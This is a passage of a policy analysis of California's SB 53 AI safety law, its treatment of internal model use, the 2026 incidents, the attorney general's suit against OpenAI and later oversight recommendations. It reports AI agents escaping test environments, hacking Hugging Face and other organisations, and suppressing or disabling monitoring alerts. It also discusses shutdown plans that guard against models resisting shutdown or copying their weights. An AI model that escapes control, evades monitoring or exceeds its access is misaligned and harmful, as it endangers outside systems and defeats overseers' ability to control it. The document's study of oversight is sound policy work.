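The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. In their first letter on the July text, dated 12 July, they did not mention the clause on publishing internal-use assessments. They were more concerned about the amount of detail in the safety protocol. They compared publishing a company's precautions for unreleased weights to a bank posting its camera locations and guard routines online.

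The comparison is partly fair, because the July text required "specific detail", but it leaves out the developer's right to redact anything that would weaken its cybersecurity. The associations replied in September that it would be better not to require sensitive information at all than to make companies justify each redaction. That would be simpler for companies, but a reader who sees a redaction at least knows that the company has left something out.

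In the September letter they objected to the new confidential summaries. They called reporting every three months unnecessary, without explaining why, and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries from OES. They wrote that the requirement could make people less safe without "ironclad safeguards".

This worry is reasonable, since the office will hold information on the unreleased models of several leading companies, but the bill already limited access to staff with a specific need to know. The associations also claimed that the working group had warned against "this level of disclosure". In the passage they quoted, the working group advised care with details of concrete vulnerabilities and said that people who can fix them should be told before the wider public. The passage does not discuss confidential summaries for a state agency.

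In both letters, they mainly objected that the bill selected companies by size. They argued, much as Newsom had in his veto message, that small companies such as DeepSeek could also build dangerous models. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on general properties of a company. The September amendments instead raised the revenue threshold.

In their September letter, the associations argued that people doing research and development before a release try new things in novel settings, and may disagree about which actions are risky. They feared that employees would report ordinary experiments as dangers to the public. Some probably would, but by then the bill protected only safety staff who had reasonable cause to believe that a danger was "specific and substantial", and a report to the attorney general does not by itself stop an experiment.

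The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association that opposed the bill outright, objected to including "highly abstract risks" such as a model evading human control. It argued that companies might be investigated for what a model could enable rather than what the model had done. It suggested basing the threshold on a model's capabilities, deployment setting and specific uses. Such a test could easily miss a model that no customer uses, depending on how the legislature wrote it.

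In the same letter, the Chamber of Progress criticized SB 53 for a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. That threshold was in SB 1047, not SB 53, so the group may have reused an objection from the year before. Like the Chamber of Commerce's coalition, it did not mention the clause on internal-use assessments.

### Anthropic, the sponsors and the absent companies

Anthropic was the only leading developer of frontier models on the committee's list of registered supporters. Its letter describes confidential summaries of the risks from "internally-deployed models", which were not in the July text, so it must refer to the September version. Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047. SB 53 was close to Anthropic's own proposal of July 2024.

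Anthropic argued that the bill would legally require practices that Anthropic and several competitors already followed. Without a legal requirement, it said, companies might cut back their safety work and disclosure to keep up with rivals. This is a good argument for the published frameworks, which competitors can read. It is less convincing for internal use, because each company's summary goes only to OES and competitors cannot check it.

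The sponsors' case for the bill fitted the July version better. The Secure AI Project complained that companies were managing severe risks "without any requirement that they inform the public". Publishing internal-use assessments would have addressed this complaint directly, but confidential summaries leave the public uninformed. The sponsors continued to support the bill. Their printed letter doesn't show what they thought of the change, because the Assembly's September floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), reprinted their July letter, including its outdated statement that developers would report incidents to the attorney general.

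The bill's academic supporters included the University of California, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and a laboratory at New York University. The University of California had another reason to support the bill, because the state was supposed to place CalCompute there if possible. Its registered support is therefore weak evidence of what its researchers thought about internal-use reporting.

Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears by name on the lists of registered supporters and opponents. They may still have taken a position, since companies can lobby through trade associations or speak to officials directly. In its letter, Anthropic named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as companies with safety frameworks similar to its own, but did not claim that any of them supported the bill.

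Open-source developers' interests come up mainly in the letters from the Chamber of Commerce's coalition. The coalition argued that a developer who publishes a model cannot report incidents involving versions that other people have modified. The committee had already accepted a related point when it limited the shutdown disclosure to models still under the developer's control. As in the debate over SB 1047, these arguments concerned models already outside the company.

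The September amendments do not seem to have won over the organised opposition. The committee listed six opponents in July, counting those that wanted amendments, and nine in September. The three groups behind the coalition's letters were still among them. These numbers may reflect positions on the older text, because groups had little time to respond to the amendments. The two houses' lists also differ, since the Chamber of Progress is missing from the Senate's list of 9 September but appears on the Assembly's list of 11 September.

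### Who asked for confidentiality

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 13 ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Removing internal-use assessments from public disclosure is the last of them. The committee doesn't say which opponents had raised the concern.

Many of the 13 changes match requests in the coalition's letter of 12 July. The coalition wanted less detail in the safety protocol, and under the September text developers need only describe their approach. It wanted model cards to count as transparency reports, and they now do. The September text also changed three things the coalition had objected to: the treatment of contractors as employees, the overlapping definitions of danger, and the attorney general's power to decide which companies the law covered.

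The coalition made no matching request about internal use in its letter. The closest was a general request that companies be able to redact "other confidential or proprietary information". The drafters left the permitted grounds for redaction unchanged, but removed the internal-use assessments from the published documents entirely.

Someone may have asked for the change later. The letter predates the committee's amendments of 16 July, so it also contains no objection to the audits or the higher penalties, both of which the September text removed. The next letter in the committee's analyses discusses the text of 5 September, by which time the change had been made, so a request made in the seven weeks between those dates would appear in neither letter. In September the coalition thanked Wiener for improvements "over the last several weeks", which suggests that discussions continued during that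 time.

The bill texts and the legislature's analyses therefore do not show who proposed confidential summaries, or why the drafters chose them over wider redactions. A trade association, a single company, the governor's office or Wiener himself could have suggested them. If the aim was to satisfy the Chamber of Commerce's coalition, it failed. The coalition also objected to the summaries and still opposed the bill the day before the Assembly passed it.

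## SB 53 in force: internal-use reports and the incidents of 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its requirements for frameworks, OES summaries and incident reports apply whether or not a company releases the model, while the transparency report is required only on release.

Safety staff who think their company is endangering the public can also complain anonymously through an internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who complained and share the complaints with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

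### A model trained in January and released in July

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes training a frontier model on 15 January 2026. On 1 February its engineers start using the model for most of their coding, and on 15 July the company releases it. Under the enacted law, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the company would have these duties:

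| Date | What the company must do | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 January | Publish a framework and follow it | Everyone | The company's general approach, with nothing required about this model |
| 15 January, training ends | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| 1 February, engineers start using the model | Follow the framework's own process for reviewing risks and safeguards | Nobody | Nothing |
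| About 1 April and 1 July | Send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use | OES | Nothing |
| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | Report it | OES | Nothing at the time; anonymised, combined information in yearly reports that start in 2027 |
| Within 24 hours, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclose it | A suitable authority, such as the police | Nothing |
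| By 15 July, release | Publish a transparency report | Everyone | The model's intended uses, summaries of the risk assessments and their results, and the role of outside evaluators |

The April and July dates apply if the company sends a summary every three months, counting from 1 January. The law doesn't specify when the count starts. If the company counted from 1 February, its summaries would be due on 1 May and 1 August, so OES would receive only one before the release. A company that chose a six-month schedule could also send just one, if six months is "reasonable".

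The first summary may be the state's first sign that the model exists, but it may not reveal even that. The law does not require the summary to name the model or to say when employees began using it or how many of them do.

The public has to wait until July, when the transparency report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments carried out under the company's framework. Since the framework has to cover in-house use, the report should arguably include what the company found between February and July. But the legislature created a separate, confidential channel for in-house assessments, and a company could argue that those assessments belong only there. Even if the report included them, the public would learn of the risks more than five months after employees started using the model. If the company decided in June not to release the model, it would never have to publish a transparency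 report about it.

### What the law leaves to the developer

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for an assessment of risk from internal use. One company might put its model in a realistic copy of its own network and measure how often the model evades monitoring. Another might have a manager write a two-page memo concluding that the risk is low. Both could send OES a summary. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require the company to hire any.

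The law also does not define "internal use", so it is unclear whether the term includes testing. SB 1047 exempted training and reasonable evaluation from its rules on use. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", but the summaries need to cover only risks from internal use. A developer could therefore argue that it need not send OES an assessment of the risk that a model will escape during a test. This ambiguity became important in 2026 because the best-known incidents happened while developers were testing their models.

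Nobody outside the company has to approve in-house use. OES must review the incident reports that developers submit, but the law does not require it to review the summaries. If an OES employee finds a summary alarming, SB 53 gives the office no power to demand further tests or stop the company from using the model.

The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to send a required document, leaves an incident unreported, makes a materially false statement about its management of catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. This could be a useful power over in-house activity. If a company commits in its framework to constant monitoring of the agents its engineers use, switching the monitoring off is a violation even if nothing goes wrong. But the power is weaker when a company commits to less. A company can find a serious risk, describe it honestly to OES and keep using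 the model as its framework allows without violating SB 53.

A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The company in the example could relax its rules for in-house use on 1 February, start using the model that day and publish the change on 3 March.

### What the state has received since January

OES takes submissions through a secure online portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents and the periodic summaries on in-house use, according to its web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can use it too. The California Department of Technology's page about the law refers developers to the portal.

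So companies have a working channel for submitting summaries, but the OES page doesn't show how many have arrived or which companies sent them. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them through a public records request.

Unless a company volunteers the information, outsiders therefore cannot find out:

- whether it has sent any summaries, and whether they were on time;
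- which in-house models it assessed, and how;
- whether it found a serious risk, and what it did next.

Outsiders can't tell whether OES has read the summaries or questioned a company about them. Because of confidentiality, they also can't judge whether SB 53's main internal-use duty has made anyone more careful.

Companies must publish their frameworks, however, so anyone can compare a company's promises with its conduct. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the case could become the first test of SB 53 and expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI disputed the allegation and said it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. The allegation alone does not show a violation, and the watchdog could not have sued under SB 53 because only the attorney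 general can seek its penalties.

The dispute concerned a released model. If OpenAI had kept it in-house, the watchdog would still have had the framework but probably little to compare it with. For the problem to come to light, an employee would have had to report it.

Much about how the law would operate was still unsettled in November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written by Ziosi, Singer, Cuéllar and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that the start of implementation would involve choices about how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort through incident information. It defended SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but also said California needed to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reached the government. Its writers are well placed to know, though not all are disinterested. By publication, one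 had moved to OES and Cuéllar had joined Anthropic.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The review need not address "deploy" or "critical safety incident", the definitions that matter most for unreleased models.

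### Whether the 2026 incidents were reportable

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, for about two and a half days. One of the two models OpenAI was testing was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during its own tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In another case, involving Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI models accessed non-public data from government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

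Supporters of rules on in-house activity had warned about events like these. But SB 53 requires a report only if an event fits one of four categories, and three of those categories clearly don't cover any of these events, based on the known facts.

One category of reportable incident covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, but only if death or bodily injury results. No account of the three cases mentions an injury. The same condition excludes a more worrying incident inside OpenAI, in which, the attorney general alleged in his later lawsuit, a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Even if the agents had copied an unreleased model's weights, this category would not have required a report unless someone was killed or injured.

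Another category covers loss of control of a frontier model. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well, but this category also requires death or bodily injury. Unauthorised access to health data can do real damage without physically injuring anyone.

A third covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, but only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The natural reading is that such a risk materialises only when harm of that size occurs. Someone could argue that a smaller attack is enough if it might have become a catastrophe, but that would make the thresholds almost pointless.

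The remaining category applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not require anyone to be hurt, and it excludes evaluations designed to provoke this behaviour.

This category fits the Hugging Face attack most closely, but the fit is still doubtful. A test of hacking ability is not necessarily designed to provoke deception, so the exclusion might not apply. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. That may have deceived Hugging Face, but the category covers deception of the developer. Breaking out of a test environment through a technical flaw does not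 necessarily deceive anyone. The Anthropic and Australian cases also raise the question of whether the model deceived its developer, which a breach of an outside system would not settle.

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener thought Newsom should have signed SB 1047. He was probably right about the reporting rule, since that bill's 72-hour deadline could have applied to a model acting on its own inside a company before anyone was hurt.

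CalMatters, a California news organisation, wrote in an article carried by Jefferson Public Radio that SB 53 "sets a high bar" for reports. The article mentions deaths, injuries and the materialisation of a catastrophic risk but omits deception, which makes the law look slightly narrower than it is. Its conclusion still holds for the attacks on outside systems.

Deception could matter more for ordinary in-house work. According to the Associated Press's account of the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this by deception while working for OpenAI's staff, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI would have had to make the first judgment about whether the behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't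 explain how to measure such an increase. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot learn from the state whether OpenAI filed one.

The reporting deadline has a weakness too, because the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time, and may never have to report an escape that nobody notices.

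### The attorney general's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, but he did not base the case on SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Neither the title page nor the opening summary mentions SB 53.

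The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant supervision, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. SB 53 could still, in principle, support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because a business practice that violates another statute can count as "unlawful".

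A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe training and testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of the tests. This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI promised, so a similar one could be made against a company that had said nothing about its safeguards.

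Bonta had practical reasons to choose these laws. Under SB 53, he would have had to show that a required report or summary was missing, that a false statement concerned catastrophic risk, or that OpenAI had broken its published framework. If the attack was not a critical safety incident, failing to report it did not violate SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets him challenge misleading statements about testing without proving that they concerned catastrophic risk.

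The remedies also differ. SB 53 provides for a fine when a large developer breaches its duties, but does not expressly let a court order the developer to change how it tests models. Bonta is asking for such an order and for OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines he seeks are smaller, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint names two OpenAI entities, so 80 violations by both would cost $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count the violations differently, but the order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more to the state than the fines.

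Bonta's complaint cites more than 80 occasions during testing when OpenAI's agents escaped its control, a count the company gave his office. IBTimes UK pointed out that OpenAI counted these incidents itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but if none involved an injury, a catastrophe or reportable deception, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of them to the state.

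Bonta used subpoenas to get more information. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported his allegation that OpenAI had replied with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and had withheld details of "the full universe of incidents". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the attorney general's office did not know the full extent of the problem. If that is correct, the state lacked basic facts about tests inside one of its largest AI companies ten months after SB 53 took effect.

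OpenAI denies that it is secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. He said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Anthropic's disclosure gives that complaint some support but does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

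The case also tests whether older laws apply to models that a company has not released. Andreessen Horowitz had argued in 2024 that technology regulation normally begins when a product reaches consumers. The nuisance claim treats testing as a danger whether or not OpenAI ever sells the model. SB 53 does not rule out that argument, because its duties add to those in other laws and it preserves existing remedies. Complying with SB 53 would therefore not by itself protect OpenAI from either claim. No court has yet ruled on them.

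## The executive order and recommendations of autumn 2026

On 18 September 2026, two months before California sued OpenAI, Newsom issued an executive order asking two state agencies how to strengthen the law. With the order, he returned to the kind of rules he had vetoed in 2024. The agencies' report of 18 November recommends outside oversight of AI companies from training onwards. It also proposes a power to limit in-house AI research, which SB 1047 did not include. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature passes them as bills.

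CalMatters attributed Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm about AI's potential for catastrophe, after the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Early in September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans". Several industry leaders then endorsed a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown in development. Newsom, who will probably run for president in 2028, also had a political reason to act. Trump rejected new federal rules, so Newsom could present California as the responsible alternative.

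Newsom had little to reverse on the timing of duties, though, because he never objected in his veto message to duties that begin before release. He complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, but by September 2026 AI agents had attacked real companies during their developers' own tests. He had also feared a "chilling effect" on the industry, which was harder to argue once some of the industry's leaders were asking for a slowdown.

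Those leaders did not necessarily want a government to impose one. In late September, according to Mondaq, top AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation. Wiener and the legislators who wrote similar laws in New York and Illinois urged the companies not to wait for new laws, but to negotiate a joint limit on the pace of development, with independent verification. Wiener's office said such an agreement would not replace action by the states.

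### What Newsom asked the agencies to study

The order put no new duty on AI companies. Newsom directed the Government Operations Agency and OES to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, with help from outside experts. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) listed four changes for them to consider:

- placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
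- having verifiers check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies produce under SB 53;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would test on an ongoing basis;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack.

All four could apply to a model that nobody outside the company uses. The verifiers would probably make the most difference, because under SB 53 a company assesses its own in-house models and no outsider has to check the result.

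Newsom was more tentative about the kill switch than the publicity suggested. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, he asked the experts to evaluate whether requiring one would be technically feasible and effective. He did not ask for limits on using AI to do AI research, an idea that appeared only in the November report.

### The auditor laws signed on 9 September

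The order also sped up two laws that Newsom had signed nine days earlier. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, requires the Government Operations Agency to set up, by 1 January 2028, a system for choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations". These are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

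Neither law does much about in-house activity by itself. The official summary of SB 813, reproduced on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lists duties for the state agency and the verifiers but none for developers. A verifier can assess any "AI system or model", so a company could invite one to examine an unreleased model, but it would not have to.

An early version of SB 813 gave companies a reason to accept certification. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side showed otherwise. The certifying bodies would have needed plans for dealing with models that act on their own and with "exfiltration", the copying of a model's weights out of the company, both of which can happen before release.

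The legislature dropped that legal benefit. By June 2026 McNerney was proposing a state commission to write voluntary standards (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*), but the final text gave the work to the existing agency. The remaining provisions will help produce qualified auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire them.

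Newsom's order requires the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and to complete key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027. These dates limit how quickly any later law could make verification compulsory.

### State standards and outside verifiers

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the 85-page report that the Government Operations Agency produced under the order, would add the missing obligation. Four outside experts advised the agency: Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

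The table compares the main recommendations with the two earlier bills.

| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, in force | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | The developer writes its own protocol and must take reasonable care | The developer writes its own framework, with no minimum standard | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit from 2026 | None required | Verification through training, development and deployment |
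| Shutdown | The developer must have the capability before training | No required capability | A verified shutdown plan; the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 48 hours for most reports |
| Loss of control without injury | Reportable if it increases the risk of critical harm | Not reportable as a loss of control | Reportable |
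| Automated AI research | The protocol must address the use of a model to create another dangerous model | No specific rule | Reports on computing power, and authority to impose a cap |

Verification during training would let the state learn promptly that training or in-house use has begun, which neither earlier bill ensured. A verifier with continuing access could observe both directly, so the law would not have to rely on the company to report when they start.

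Wiblin describes this access as broad. Verifiers could reach the people and information they needed, and the state would see their findings unredacted. Companies would have to prove that they complied with the standards. If a company could not, a court could make that proof a condition of developing any further models.

That last power could stop a training run before anyone was hurt. The first version of SB 1047 would have barred developers from beginning training while an unreasonable risk remained, but the Assembly removed that rule in June 2024. Under the new proposal, a judge would decide whether a company had met a written standard, which is a more definite test than unreasonable risk. How much protection this provides depends on the standard, which the state has not yet written.

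In 2024 Anthropic thought prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, and California is now proposing them roughly on that schedule. The state would refer to national and international standards, which may reduce the risk of inventing poor ones, though it would still have to choose among them.

It isn't yet clear who would have to meet the standards. Governor Newsom announced baseline standards for "all AI developers", while Wiblin refers to every large frontier AI company. A law limited to large companies would face Newsom's own objection to SB 1047, that smaller models can be just as dangerous, while one covering all developers would revive the start-ups' objection to the cost.

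The verifiers would also need some independence from the companies they examined. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. According to CalMatters, the report recommends that the state license verifiers and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise. It also suggests lawmakers consider letting officials assign the evaluations, so that companies could no longer pick their own verifiers.

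Wiblin supports the plan but says there are too few qualified evaluators to audit every leading company in depth. If the law required continuous verification before more evaluators were available, some of it would probably be superficial.

The new plan has no obvious counterpart to SB 1047's ban on ordinary in-house use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The state could add a similar ban to its minimum standards. Otherwise, a company that met the standards could keep using such a model until the danger became imminent enough for an emergency order.

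### Reporting and emergency shutdown

Under the recommendations, a developer would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, so the Hugging Face attack would have been reportable. But a 48-hour deadline helps only if the company notices the incident, and OpenAI learned of that attack days later, from the victim. Continuous verification could help too, if the verifiers checked how well a company monitored its agents.

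A broad definition could also produce many reports, which is why Newsom's earlier working group preferred a narrow list. OpenAI alone counted more than 80 losses of control during testing. The events of 2026 strengthen the case for a wider list, but OES would need enough technical staff to read the reports.

The report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would restore part of what the legislature removed from SB 53 in 2025. The change would not necessarily help ordinary engineers, whom SB 53 covers only if their work includes managing safety risks.

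The proposed shutdown rules would require every covered company to have a tested plan for stopping its models and an independent evaluator to check that plan. The company would have to look for ways the plan might fail, such as the model resisting shutdown, the model copying its weights elsewhere, or outsiders getting access to the shutdown controls. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down but did not expressly require this kind of testing.

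The state could also order a shutdown itself. Saxena explains in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that this power would apply when a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. A legally binding order might be enough if the developer was refusing to act, but it would add little if the developer had lost control of the model. Stopping the model would then depend on the plan the company had tested beforehand.

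An emergency order would take effect immediately, so a company that disputed it would presumably have to switch off its model before going to court. Wiblin expects companies to challenge the power on due process grounds, arguing that the state had deprived them of property or liberty without a fair procedure. A mistaken order against a public service could cut off many customers who depend on the model. Stopping an in-house model would mostly disrupt the developer's own work, so the state could more easily justify acting before holding a hearing.

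### The cap on automated AI research

The report proposed requiring companies to tell the state every quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Neither earlier bill contained anything like these proposals on automated AI research.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 of them to run AI agents that design and test new models. Under a 25% cap, it would have to move 15,000 chips to other work, such as serving customers. The cap would apply even if the company never released the models, and without proof that any particular model was dangerous.

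A cap on the share of chips that agents can use would not stop their total use from growing. If the same company doubled its supply to 200,000 chips, it could give the agents 50,000, more than it used before the cap, and still comply. Better agents would also get more research done on each chip. The state could address the growth in chips by capping the total instead, but it would then have to decide how much research was too much for companies of very different sizes.

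The terms would be just as difficult to define. Wiblin warns that companies might relabel AI research as something else. If an agent improves the software that sorts a company's data, and the company later uses that data to train a model, it is hard to say whether the agent was doing AI research. The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". A company could easily avoid a cap that used this definition by having an engineer approve each step while the agents did nearly all the work.

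The agency would hold the power in reserve. *Newsom*, a campaign page from AI Special Session, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The state could impose one once automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. The campaign wants legislators to enact a cap at once because, it argues, technology moves faster than government and it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

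Wiblin also thinks limits are needed urgently, within nine months at most. He cites evidence that AI systems could be doing essentially all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027, and he thinks progress might then become several times faster.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing about federal policy in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* before the California report came out, agreed that companies were moving rapidly towards fully automated research. They were less sure how much this would speed up AI progress or whether it would cause severe risks. They wanted governments to specify danger thresholds first, then give any company that crossed one incentives to move resources to safer work. They also feared that governments would implement such rules badly.

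California's plan also puts measurement before limits. The quarterly reports are worth having on either view, since the state needs to know how companies use their computing power today before it can sensibly set a cap or decide that none is needed. People disagree about an immediate cap mainly because they disagree about how soon automated research could become dangerous. If Wiblin is right about 2027, waiting for several quarterly reports could easily make a cap too late to help.

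### Reactions from companies, critics and Becerra

Anthropic welcomed the report cautiously. Tino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, who co-led Newsom's earlier working group, told CalMatters that Anthropic was encouraged to see progress on matters such as independent evaluation. In the remarks CalMatters quoted, he did not mention the cap or emergency shutdowns. Wiblin points out that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company. Verification therefore has some support from the companies it would affect, though they may disagree with the state about who chooses the evaluators and what happens when a company fails.

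CalMatters quoted no trade association in its account of the release. Little can be inferred from this, because the business groups that fought SB 1047 and SB 53 wrote their letters about specific bill texts, and in November they had no new text to oppose.

Safety organisations responded much more favourably. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the report "tightly focused on the most important things", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, urged Newsom and the legislature to act immediately. These reactions come from the governor's press material, and his office had no reason to include critics.

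The main argument against state regulation was still, as in 2024, that it would create a patchwork of rules. In July 2026, members of Congress led by Jay Obernolte proposed the FRONTIER Act, partly to avoid this. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reported that the bill would set national standards for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its sponsors therefore accept much of what California wants to require, and object mainly to each state requiring it separately.

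A company could also make that objection in court. Besides due process, Wiblin expects companies to argue that the rules violate free speech and that California is regulating beyond its borders. The last argument may be strongest against the cap, if a company does its AI research in another state. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override the state's rules soon, but he supports the plan and bases his view on conversations in Washington.

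Xavier Becerra's reaction matters most, because he becomes governor on 4 January 2027. He called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin noticed that this list left out the cap. Becerra did not reject the cap, and he may have chosen the parts that were easiest to explain. But if he wanted the cap, he would have had good reason to say so, and nothing he has promised commits him to it.

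### How the recommendations could become law

Legislators could pass the recommendations in three ways. The table assumes that they do so in 2027.

| Route | Votes needed | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 21 in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly | 1 January 2028 |
| Urgency measure | 27 in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly | The day the governor signs it |
| Bill in a special session called by the governor | 21 in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly | About three months after the special session ends |

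Under the state constitution, a law passed in a special session takes effect immediately only if it is an urgency measure, which requires a larger majority. Otherwise it takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, so if a session ended on 28 February 2027, the law would apply from 30 May. Wiblin's account of about three months implies the 91-day rule, while *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that the law would take effect immediately.

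Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so an urgency measure could pass without Republican votes. But it would need nearly every Democrat in the Assembly, and neither earlier bill came close to two-thirds there. SB 1047 got 48 votes on final passage and SB 53 got 45. Public alarm has grown since then, but the proposed rules are also stricter. Wiblin worries that needing a two-thirds majority would make it harder to pass the strictest rules, and the cap is an obvious candidate for removal.

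Newsom wanted to finish before he left office. In late November he said that waiting for the new administration would mean acting "five, six months later", according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). He was ready to call a special session if legislative leaders agreed.

The legislative calendar makes that unlikely. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the old two-year session ended on 30 November and all its pending bills expired. The new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December to organise itself, then breaks until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office. Micheli expected Becerra and the legislative leaders to decide together whether AI bills would move faster than others.

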